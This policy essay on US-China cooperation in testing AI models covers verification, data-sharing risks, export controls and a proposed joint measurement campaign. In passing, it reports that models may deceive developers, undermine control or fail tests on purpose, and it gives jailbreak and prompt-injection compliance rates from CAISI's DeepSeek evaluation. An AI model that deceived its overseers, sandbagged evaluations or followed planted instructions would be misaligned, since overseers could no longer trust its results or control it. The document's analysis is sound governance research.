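AI researchers in the two countries know one another better than Western and Soviet geophysicists did before the IGY. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua, founded the dialogues. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the meetings.

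After a first meeting near Oxford, the scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed "red lines", things that AI systems must not be able to do. These included copying or improving themselves without human involvement, seeking power, deceiving their creators, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for research into how to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed evidence that some models already deceive their developers or undermine attempts to control them, and asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

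The signatories have included people from companies as well as universities. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at Anthropic signed the Venice statement. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. But participants attend as individuals, and none can promise access to a company's models.

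Their red lines also depend on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably. To enforce a ban on models that can copy themselves, testers would have to agree on a task that shows the ability, how much help the model may have, and how often it must succeed. They would also have to allow for a model that recognises the test and fails on purpose. IDAIS has produced agreement on which abilities would be dangerous, which is roughly where the IGY's planners were when they had chosen their subjects but not yet written the instructions for observers.

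### Two bodies that assess the evidence

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Over thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the European Union. The United States took part in the first full edition a year earlier but declined to back this one.

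The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, with no more than two from any one country, and include scientists from the United States and China. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN.

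Both bodies assess existing evidence and do not test models themselves. When two laboratories report different results for the same model, the bodies' experts can describe the conflict and suggest reasons for it, but they cannot rerun the test under common conditions. They also depend on what developers and institutes choose to publish. A measurement campaign could supply the comparable results that both bodies lack, and it would need bodies like these, which the IGY did not have, to interpret those results.

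The American votes and refusals are a warning for anyone planning such a campaign. Trump's objection to global regulation does not fully explain why his administration opposed one body and withheld support from the other, since neither can make rules. The administration seems more willing to deal with China directly.

### Checking promises without trusting the other side

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European researchers on how the United States and China could check each other's AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) begins with lessons from past cooperation, then examines how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. For example, "AI must remain under human control" is too vague to check, while "An outside laboratory ran these ten tests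 on this model before its release" is specific enough.

Three approaches have been discussed: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight relies on people such as auditors or inspectors, who examine records, question staff or test a model. The Antarctic Treaty uses this approach by letting observers enter any station. Oversight is the most familiar of the three, but it would require a company to let outsiders near its secrets.

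Proof relies on mathematics, as with a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's file produces a different code, but the code reveals almost nothing about the model. If a developer publishes the fingerprint before a test, an inspector who later has access to the file can repeat the calculation to check whether the developer has swapped the model. This would help with the problem SecureBio had when variants of GPT-6.2 Astra behaved differently under one name. It would not reveal whether the developer had a more capable model it had never mentioned.

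Infrastructure-based checks focus on the chips and data centres that train and run the models. For example, chips might keep a secure record of the work they have done. The closest parallel in the test-ban talks is the seismic station near a test site, which recorded explosions whether or not the host announced them. The approaches support one another, because a file's fingerprint is useful only if somebody also knows that the computer ran that file, which requires either a trusted inspector or trusted hardware.

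Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. They hope to prepare for a time when more capable AI requires more ambitious measures. The Group of Scientific Experts did the same kind of preparatory work in seismology, and governments used its design many years later.

A measurement campaign would need less verification than a treaty, because its members would not be promising to limit anything. Participants would still want to verify that a partner had tested the model it named, followed the agreed method and reported all the results, including the embarrassing ones.

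### American tests of Chinese models

The United States can already evaluate many Chinese models without permission, because CAISI can download the open-weight ones and run them on its own computers.

CAISI published its first large evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. It used 19 tests to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones.

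The differences in security were larger. When the testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were twelve times as likely as the American models to follow hostile instructions planted by attackers. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

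The presentation of CAISI's evaluation invited suspicion. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described it as "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favouring the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. Buyers may well want to know this, but a Chinese institute would hardly accept it as a neutral measure in a joint test. The software developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation political and pointed out that CAISI had shown no hidden code or data theft in DeepSeek's models.

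CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 may have measured filters as well as the models themselves. People can use the two American models only through their developers' services, which may add filters, while CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights without any. This is less of a problem where CAISI used gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model. Testing DeepSeek without filters is a reasonable way to assess misuse, since anyone can run it that way, but the scores do not show how DeepSeek's own service would have behaved.

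The American-Soviet dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests also arose from differences in conditions between the two countries. The governments made progress when each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. CAISI and a Chinese institute could similarly run one model with the same safeguards, prompts and scoring rules, and check whether they get the same result.

Chinese testers cannot easily evaluate the leading American models as CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's. Most are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to theirs in China. A joint campaign would give Chinese testers access they lack. The Americans would gain less as long as the best Chinese models remain free to download, but they would gain more if the campaign also covered models that Chinese companies had not released.

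## How security concerns would limit the sharing of AI test data

Two institutes that tested the same model would still have to decide how much to share with each other. Besides a score, each would have the test questions, a record of everything the model did and sometimes a description of how someone got past its safeguards. Some of this material would help criminals, some would mainly help a competing company or government, and a little would spoil the test for everyone.

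### What each kind of data could give away

Test methods are the easiest to share. They include the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the scoring rules, and the Network already publishes guidance on them. The exception is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction significantly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their reasoning models. A new technique of this kind could be as useful to a rival developer as to a tester.

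Test items are riskier to share. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post written for the Network, points out that tests of weapons or hacking skills may need detailed questions and answers on those skills. Such a dataset is dangerous even if no model is ever trained or tested on it, and a developer who wants a model with those skills could use it to measure progress. Questions about everyday culture carry neither risk, but like other test items, they lose their value if they get into training data.

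Scores reveal much less. A criminal could use them to choose a model, but would still have to get it to help. Companies and governments have more to lose, because rivals could learn from an unreleased model's score how far ahead or behind they are.

A full transcript records what the model wrote and which tools it used. It usually includes the test item, so sharing it carries all the risks of sharing the item, plus two more. If the model succeeded at a dangerous task, the transcript contains the solution. A rival can also train its own model on the transcripts, a practice called distillation. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this. A campaign that ran 500 tasks ten times on each of six models would produce 30,000 transcripts, and American officials would probably object to handing them over even if every task were harmless.

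Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, but that it hurts the company that reports it and may show attackers a weakness. The risk of attack mostly passes once the company has fixed the flaw, so delaying the technical details until then helps. If an AI model broke into other systems during the incident, their owners would also want a say in what the report revealed.

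Details of safeguards help attackers for as long as the safeguards are in use. ISED warns that publishing everything about a test of jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) would in effect give the public a playbook. It suggests sending such findings securely to the developer or to government institutes. But Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluating monitoring systems together does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating models. That is reasonable for developing the tests but harder to accept for sharing the results, because attackers could use a list of attacks that got past a working monitor.

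A closed model's weights are the most sensitive data to share. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports a concern that a central testing body might need to copy models to evaluate them, which could damage the developers' business and spread the models before they had been adequately tested. Sharing an open-weight model with testers doesn't add these risks because its weights are already public.

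These are rough ratings of the risks for a closed frontier model:

| Data | Help to attackers | Gain for a rival | Loss of trade secrets | Models trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Low, except for jailbreaks | Medium if they include elicitation techniques | Low | Low |
| Test items | High for weapons and hacking, otherwise low | Medium for dangerous abilities | Low | High |
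| Scores | Low | Medium for unreleased models | Medium for unreleased models | None |
| Full transcripts | High for weapons and hacking, otherwise low | High, through distillation | Medium | High |
| Incident reports | High until the developer fixes the flaw | Low | Medium | Low |
| Details of safeguards | High | Low | Medium | Medium, if models learn how to evade monitors |
| Model weights | High | High | High | None |

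### Single answers and summary scores

Under the IGY's rule, single readings were open, but governments could classify finished products. In an AI testing campaign, a transcript would be the closest equivalent to a single reading, and a score or an analysis would be a finished product.

For the most dangerous tests, full records are more sensitive than summary results, the reverse of what this rule assumes. Unlike a single pressure reading, a transcript of a model carrying out a working cyberattack is useful without further context. An institute that reports only that the model solved 12 of 40 such tasks gives an attacker nothing he can use. The seismologists in Geneva had a milder version of this problem, since governments shared a signal's arrival time more readily than the full recording.

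Transcripts are not always more sensitive than the results drawn from them. For a test of everyday knowledge in Hindi, the transcripts are about as harmless as the scores. An analysis can be more dangerous than any single transcript behind it, for instance if it explains which kinds of request get past a company's filters. Even scores reveal more in bulk, because a monthly series for unreleased models would show how quickly a company was improving.

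The subject of a test therefore matters at least as much as the form of the data. This makes the rule harder for officials to apply, because it may take a biologist to tell whether a model's failed answer was useless or nearly right. Reading 30,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Judge models would be faster, but the third joint exercise showed how unreliable they can be. In practice, officials would probably withhold every transcript about weapons or hacking, including many harmless ones, and decide about the rest according to the risk of distillation.

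### Which research rivals could do together

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including Bengio, consider what rivals could safely share across all AI safety research, and they weigh four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones, or it might mainly help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets about another technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. The rival might also use its access to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

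They apply these risks to four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. They consider it one of the two safer areas, because a check can often be limited to facts that both sides already know. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the others will be able to see.

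Verification still has risks. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre might also learn about its security systems, and a partner that helped design a check could build in a flaw that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

Protocols, the other safer area, are written procedures and standards, like the Network's guidance for testers. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so they need not reveal any secrets. They would include a common definition of an AI incident and a standard for protecting model weights, though each company would have to keep its actual defences secret. The main problem with protocols is political, since governments and companies try to shape standards to their own advantage.

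Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. For example, computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a rival would be unlikely to gain a large advantage unnoticed, because all parties would have access to the same system. This argument is weak for software, which the rival could copy and use on its own computers. They are more convincing on testing frameworks such as Britain's Inspect, which a country can share without revealing much about its own systems.

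Evaluations are the other area where cooperation is harder, and they would make up most of a campaign. Measuring a model is unlikely to improve it directly, but elicitation techniques might, and a hacking test may draw on sensitive knowledge. Partners can write a benchmark together with little danger, but a joint testing exercise may give each of them privileged access to models and testing systems, which they could then compromise. The paper finds less risk in tests for false or biased content and in research on whether evaluations are reliable.

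These verdicts only compare the areas with one another. Bucknall and colleagues do not want governments to avoid the two harder areas, and they leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, so their caution about evaluations does not come from opposition to cooperation. But evaluations include tests as different as a quiz about Ethiopian culture and an attempt to break into a server, and that difference matters more for a campaign than the verdict on evaluations in general.

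### American export rules

Export law could stop an exchange even if the scientists on both sides thought it was safe. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company had to switch off both models for all its customers.

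Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to concerns about vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a review of national security concerns.

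As written, the order would have shut out British testers as well as Chinese ones. A campaign could survive an 18-day interruption, but on 12 June nobody outside the government could have known how long it would last. Other countries might hesitate to pay for tests of American models if the US government could withdraw the models overnight. They would want an exemption for the participating institutes before testing began.

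A newer rule, in force since 19 November, affects where a shared test computer could be located. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop people getting round the limits on chip exports by using computers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned users, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

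Singapore might otherwise be a good place for a shared computer, since its institute has already run tests for other countries. The rule does not forbid one. Testing a model generally takes much less computing power than training it, so it may not count as "significant", and a Chinese state laboratory may not count as a company. But the organisers would need clear answers from American officials before they bought any chips. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. The Treasury has also been negotiating with China about AI, so an exception for a joint campaign could come from a department that already knows about the talks.

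### China's draft controls

On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, and they took comments until 15 November. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), puts 23 of the 40 under AI, in the fields of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The introduction to an American translation of the list, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), explains that it separates prohibited technologies, which may not leave China under any circumstances, from restricted ones, whose exporters have to go through a review.

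China's commerce ministry wants, for example, to prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to restrict the export of technology that uses AI to look for software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

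These are some of the abilities that foreign governments would most like to measure. A Chinese institute could probably still report how well a model did on a hacking test, since a score is not really a technology. Exporting the model itself might require a licence or be illegal.

The draft is much more lenient about everything else a campaign would need. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to Xinhua, exporters would get automatic licences for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Chinese participants could therefore publish their test methods or propose them as standards with little trouble.

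AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models with restricted technology when somebody deploys them abroad, but not access through a programming interface. A foreign tester could send questions to such a model over the internet, but moving its weights to a shared computer in Singapore would bring it under the controls. A Chinese company that ran the model on its own cloud servers abroad could qualify for an automatic licence. The American order of June was stricter about access, because it stopped foreigners from using the two models at all.

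Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register before they export a listed technology, and state who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. Registration can be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement.

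The ministry also promised extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Chinese institutes might therefore find it easier to share technology with that group than with the Network.

### Sharing only part of the data

The most cautious arrangement would be to share only methods. Each institute would follow an agreed procedure with its own questions and models, and publish a description of what it did. Very little could leak, but nobody would learn whether two institutes got the same result from the same model, and mistakes like the misnamed file in the third joint exercise could easily go unnoticed.

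Institutes could also report scores in broad bands, such as 20–40% or 40–60%. Everyone would agree on the width of the bands beforehand, as was done with the resolution of sensors on Open Skies flights. For a small test, this would lose only a modest amount of information because the exact score is not very precise. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

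Reporting scores in bands loses more information when many institutes pool their results. If ten of them each used 100 new questions of the same kind, the combined interval would shrink to about two percentage points either side, but bands 20 points wide would hide most of that precision. If a model's true score were 40%, on the boundary between two bands, two institutes that tested it separately would put it in different bands about half the time and appear to disagree. If a later version's score rose from 41% to 59%, the published results would show no change.

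ISED recommends that an impartial outside body keep a large part of each dataset secret. Holding back a few questions is not enough, because developers can generate similar ones from those they have seen. The hidden part also helps detect contamination. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on hidden ones of equal difficulty, its training data probably included some of the published set. For dangerous subjects, the outside body can describe how experts wrote and checked the questions and publish a few invented examples.

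ISED suggests the Network's members for this role. Beijing would be unlikely to regard a group that includes CAISI and no Chinese institute as impartial. ISED's wider scheme also leaves rival governments with no group that fits them well. It proposes a limited account for the public, more detail for trusted bodies such as governments, and the fullest findings for the model's developer. A rival government needs more than the public gets, but few people would call it trusted.

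Secret test questions are also harder to check, because outsiders cannot spot a wrong answer in an answer key they have never seen. If the holder sends the questions to the model through the developer's own service, the developer can record them and train on them later.

A secured computer could solve this last problem. The developer would load an encrypted copy of the model, and the holder would load encrypted questions. The machine would decrypt both only in a protected area that neither party could read, run a program that both had inspected, and release the score. A digital fingerprint could confirm that the developer had supplied the right model. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations suggesting that secure testing environments can keep test data private, but these are far from a system that two hostile governments would trust with a frontier model.

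Their trust would depend partly on the hardware. The most capable AI chips are American designs, and a Chinese developer could reasonably worry that they contain a backdoor. If the computer were in China, an American developer would worry about what people with physical access might do to it.

The scientific drawback may be greater. If only a score leaves the machine, nobody can tell whether the model recognised the test, refused to answer or failed because a file was missing. A judge model inside the machine could count such cases, but the participants would then have to trust its counts.

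Alternatively, testers from both countries could read a random sample of transcripts in a closed room and take no copies away. If 1% of the transcripts had a particular fault, a sample of 300 would include at least one faulty transcript about 95% of the time. At five minutes per transcript, reading the sample would take about 25 hours. The readers would still remember what they had read, so for transcripts about weapons or hacking, each government would probably insist on vetting the other's readers.

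## Whether an eighteen-month AI measurement campaign could work

A campaign could avoid most of these restrictions if it left out weapons and hacking and tested only models that anyone can download. It would be far less ambitious than the IGY, and it would miss the unreleased models that worry people most. It might still show how closely institutes in rival countries agree when they test the same model.

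### Proposals so far

Published plans for an AI version of the IGY are hard to find, if any exist. Scholars who propose international AI bodies usually model them on other institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 survey, lists the UN's civil aviation agency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements, but not the IGY. The plans cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) include a scheme for coordinated pauses, a framework convention and a multinational consortium. An essay in APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, presents the IGY as an example to scientists whose governments are shutting out foreign colleagues, but it is about international science in general.

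The closest idea in current diplomacy comes from China. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written shortly before the September talks, mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. The think tank wanted officials, scientists, companies and safety groups from both countries to meet and work out what this meant. It added that the United States would want to coordinate with its allies before seriously considering any joint scheme with China. The two governments have not announced any joint tests since.

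### A consortium, an expert panel and a joint laboratory

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses a conflict of interest. If a developer needs an evaluator's approval and can choose the evaluator, the least demanding evaluators will get the most business. The proposed consortium would certify evaluators for particular kinds of risk and could decide which of them tested each frontier model. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would warn the other evaluators and coordinate a response, such as a pause in training.

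Somebody would therefore act on the results, which is an advantage over a campaign. But developers would have to accept evaluators they had not chosen, and governments would have to enforce the consortium's decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the consortium might turn into a lobbying group or fall behind the industry, and that members might join to learn from others without contributing. They also warn that distrust between East and West may make it hard for Western countries to check developers in the East. They suggest that if support is limited, the consortium could start with a small trial involving willing evaluators and at least one developer. A campaign could serve as that trial.

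An expert panel requires much less of its members than a measurement campaign would. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for one to inform policymakers and the public in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023). A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) argues from the experience of climate change that countries need a shared, science-based understanding of a problem before they can act on it together. Governments have since moved much closer to this design with the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel.

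Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates three jobs: generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He thinks the safety report synthesises evidence well but nobody is forming a consensus, so he wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to do it. A campaign would only generate evidence, which he thinks many people already do, though he says some key evidence remains very scarce. His model is the IPCC, which uses standard terms for degrees of likelihood when its experts disagree, but such terms would not settle a conflict between two laboratories' results.

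Plans for a joint laboratory are more ambitious. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a safety project that would give researchers exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. Chatham House, discussing a "CERN for AI", adds that such a body could negotiate access to several companies' systems and compare them. It also notes that big scientific projects tend to run late. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent over a decade on CERN's largest particle collider, although data centres are quicker to expand. The laboratory would probably not own the most capable models, so it would still depend on what companies told it.

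*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) would solve that problem by having the laboratory build the best models. It proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries could have the same model at the same time, and neither would fear that the other was about to dominate it. A promise to share would not be credible, because either country could keep a better model secret. The joint laboratory is supposed to remove this temptation by staying ahead of everyone else. But each government would still want to know whether the other had a better model elsewhere, so the plan would need the kind of verification it was meant to make unnecessary.

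A campaign would produce results for the same models, obtained by rival institutes under the same conditions, without giving anyone authority over companies or requiring rivals to build anything together. The other designs need something like this. A consortium can hardly certify an evaluator without knowing how accurate the evaluator's tests are, and the experts on a panel need comparable results, which they often lack at present. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites research on how often attacks get past a model's safeguards, which found that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences."

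### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Ten institutes take part, two of them American, two Chinese and six from other countries. China has institutions that could do the work. In July 2025, for example, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 language models for seven kinds of risk.

All ten institutes test the same two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so that the United States and China each have one of their own models tested. Each institute downloads the same files, checks their digital fingerprints and runs the models without extra filters. The protocol fixes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, temperature, token limit and scoring rules. Institutes should keep their copies because the US government reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models in 2026. American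 technology companies objected, and the government had not acted by September, according to the Center for American Progress.

The eighteen months begin with a three-month pilot, in which every institute runs the same 40 tasks five times. The institutes look for misnamed files, dead internet connections and instructions that people read in different ways. They keep the scores private. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which presents a method for testing models for particular uses, withheld its first results because people tend to quote any published figure as a fact about the model.

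Four three-month rounds follow. For each round, every institute writes 156 new tasks, as many as the third joint exercise used, at a rate of twelve a week. The tasks cover subjects such as fraud and leaks of personal data. The organisers pool all 1,560 tasks and assign them at random, 156 to each institute. If a government wrote tasks to favour its own country's model, most of them would therefore go to other institutes. The last three months are for analysis, which the IGY left to whoever wanted to do it.

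The organisers could start from the results format in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common schema and public archive for AI evaluations. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on fourteen existing tests and compared their scores with the official ones item by item, which revealed details that average scores might have hidden. It traced some of the disagreements to software that had changed the order of the rows in a dataset. For one test, none of the items in the two versions matched. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and chance could explain the rest.

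The work would be fairly cheap. At five minutes a transcript, people at each institute could read one full run of both models in 26 hours per round. Finding a government department that wants to pay for it may be harder. In a paper for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier describes a US Senate working group that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and put much less emphasis on research into AI's risks.

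### What ten institutes would learn that one could not

In the third joint exercise, one model passed an average of 46% of its tasks. Suppose a single institute gets that result on 156 randomly chosen tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between this result and the one the institute would get with unlimited tasks of the same kind. It equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks. Here that is 4.0 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±8 points. To shrink the margin to ±2, the institute would need about 2,400 tasks.

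This margin covers only the luck of the draw. Another institute might read the scoring rules more strictly or have a slower connection, and so get a lower result however many tasks it ran. Let τ stand for the standard deviation of such differences between institutes. If *k* institutes each draw *n* tasks of their own, the variance of their pooled average is

τ²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nk*)

The standard error is the square root of this. The table shows what it comes to for a pass rate of 46%.

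| Institutes (*k*) | Tasks each (*n*) | Differences between institutes (τ) | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 5 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 156 | 5 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 78 | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 156 | 2 points | 1.4 points |

The institute with 2,400 tasks has a margin of about ±10 points once differences between institutes are counted, not the ±2 it thought. Ten institutes with 1,560 tasks between them do much better, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Even an unlimited supply of tasks would only lower that to 1.6. Persuading the institutes to work more alike, so that the standard deviation between them (τ) falls from 5 points to 2, helps more and costs less.

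The formula assumes that each institute uses its own tasks. If all ten used the same 156, anything odd about that set would affect all their results, and the average would be much less precise than the table shows. The formula also assumes that the institutes' errors are independent, which is false when a model recognises the test.

The value of 5 points for τ is a guess. The third exercise could not supply a real one, because Singapore ran all the main tests. Measuring τ would be the campaign's most useful result, and the pilot is the place to start, because there the institutes do run the same tasks. The usual method comes from an international standard, ISO 5725, whose formula appears in *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data:

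*S*<sub>R</sub>² = *S*<sub>m</sub>² + (1 − 1/*r*)*S*<sub>r</sub>²

Here *S*<sub>m</sub> is the standard deviation of the institutes' averages, *S*<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of repeated runs within one institute, and *r* is the number of repeats. *S*<sub>R</sub> is how far a single run at another institute would typically fall from the overall average. If *S*<sub>m</sub> is 5.2 points, *S*<sub>r</sub> is 3 points and *r* is 5, then *S*<sub>R</sub> is about 5.9 points. Some of the variation in the averages is noise left over from the repeats, and removing it gives τ = √(5.2² − 3²/5), or about 5.0 points.

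Even then, ten institutes would give only a rough answer. If their averages had a standard deviation of 5.2 points in the pilot, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 3.6 and 9.5. That range would still show whether a three-point difference between an American and a Chinese result was worth arguing about.

How many repeats an institute needs depends on the test. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scores models' safety without an answer key. For a model with its safety training intact, a single run differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points out of 100, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. The second figure understates the error because those nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, an average of nine new ones would typically be off by nearly three points.

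Results from judge models can be less repeatable. In one case described in *Beyond Leaderboards*, the estimated effect of a change was +23.3 percentage points at first and −9.3 when the testers repeated the experiment. They now compare any difference between two set-ups with the spread of repeated runs before reporting it, and a campaign could copy this rule. Other tests are steadier. For *DERELAB* (2026), eight models answered 20 random sets of questions about rules that have exceptions, and about 95% of the variation in accuracy persisted from one set to the next. But some of that consistency must come from large differences between the models, and the figure doesn't measure how far a second laboratory's results would have differed.

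### The pace of AI

AI evaluators could not spend seven years preparing, as the IGY's organisers did. The best score on an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by another 21 points during the eighteen-month campaign.

Much of the IGY's preparation went into things that evaluators already have or do not need. Governments had to equip ships and build stations in Antarctica, and Moscow took eighteen months to accept its invitation. AI institutes already have computers and shared testing software, and they have run three joint exercises. Scientists could also draft the protocol before their governments agree to anything. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, when official cooperation had stalled,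 where researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared how their countries regulate frontier models.

Reaching agreement may take longer than the technical work. The Network needed twenty months to produce guidance on automated scoring alone, and adding Chinese institutes would be unlikely to speed up the process. A year of preparation seems optimistic but possible, provided the organisers start from the Network's guidance.

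During the campaign, the organisers could keep the procedure fixed while replacing the tasks and adding new models. They would include gpt-oss and Kimi K3 in every round as references. These models' files never change, so if both suddenly do better, the new tasks are probably easier. Suppose a reference model passes 46% of the tasks in round one and 56% in round three, and a new model passes 60% in round three. The new model is 4 percentage points ahead of the reference, but comparing its score with the reference's round-one score would give a lead of 14 points.

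The reference models also cannot learn from leaked tasks, because their training ended before anyone wrote the tasks. A newer model could have trained on leaked tasks, so the organisers would compare its results on old and fresh ones.

Individual scores would still go out of date, so the organisers would need to publish each round within weeks. An estimate of τ should last longer than a score, but probably not for many years, because institutes that agree closely about a model that answers questions may disagree a good deal about an agent that works alone for a day.

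### Models that companies keep to themselves

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. A campaign limited to open-weight models would leave out these internal models, and careful statistics could not correct for their absence.

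The campaign could still make the companies' own tests easier to trust. A company that wanted its results taken seriously would run the campaign's protocol on gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as well as on its own unreleased model. If the company's staff found that Kimi K3 passed 47% of the tasks, and the ten institutes had found 46%, the staff were probably using the method properly. If the staff found 65%, nobody should rely on their figure for the unreleased model either. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988 provided a similar check.

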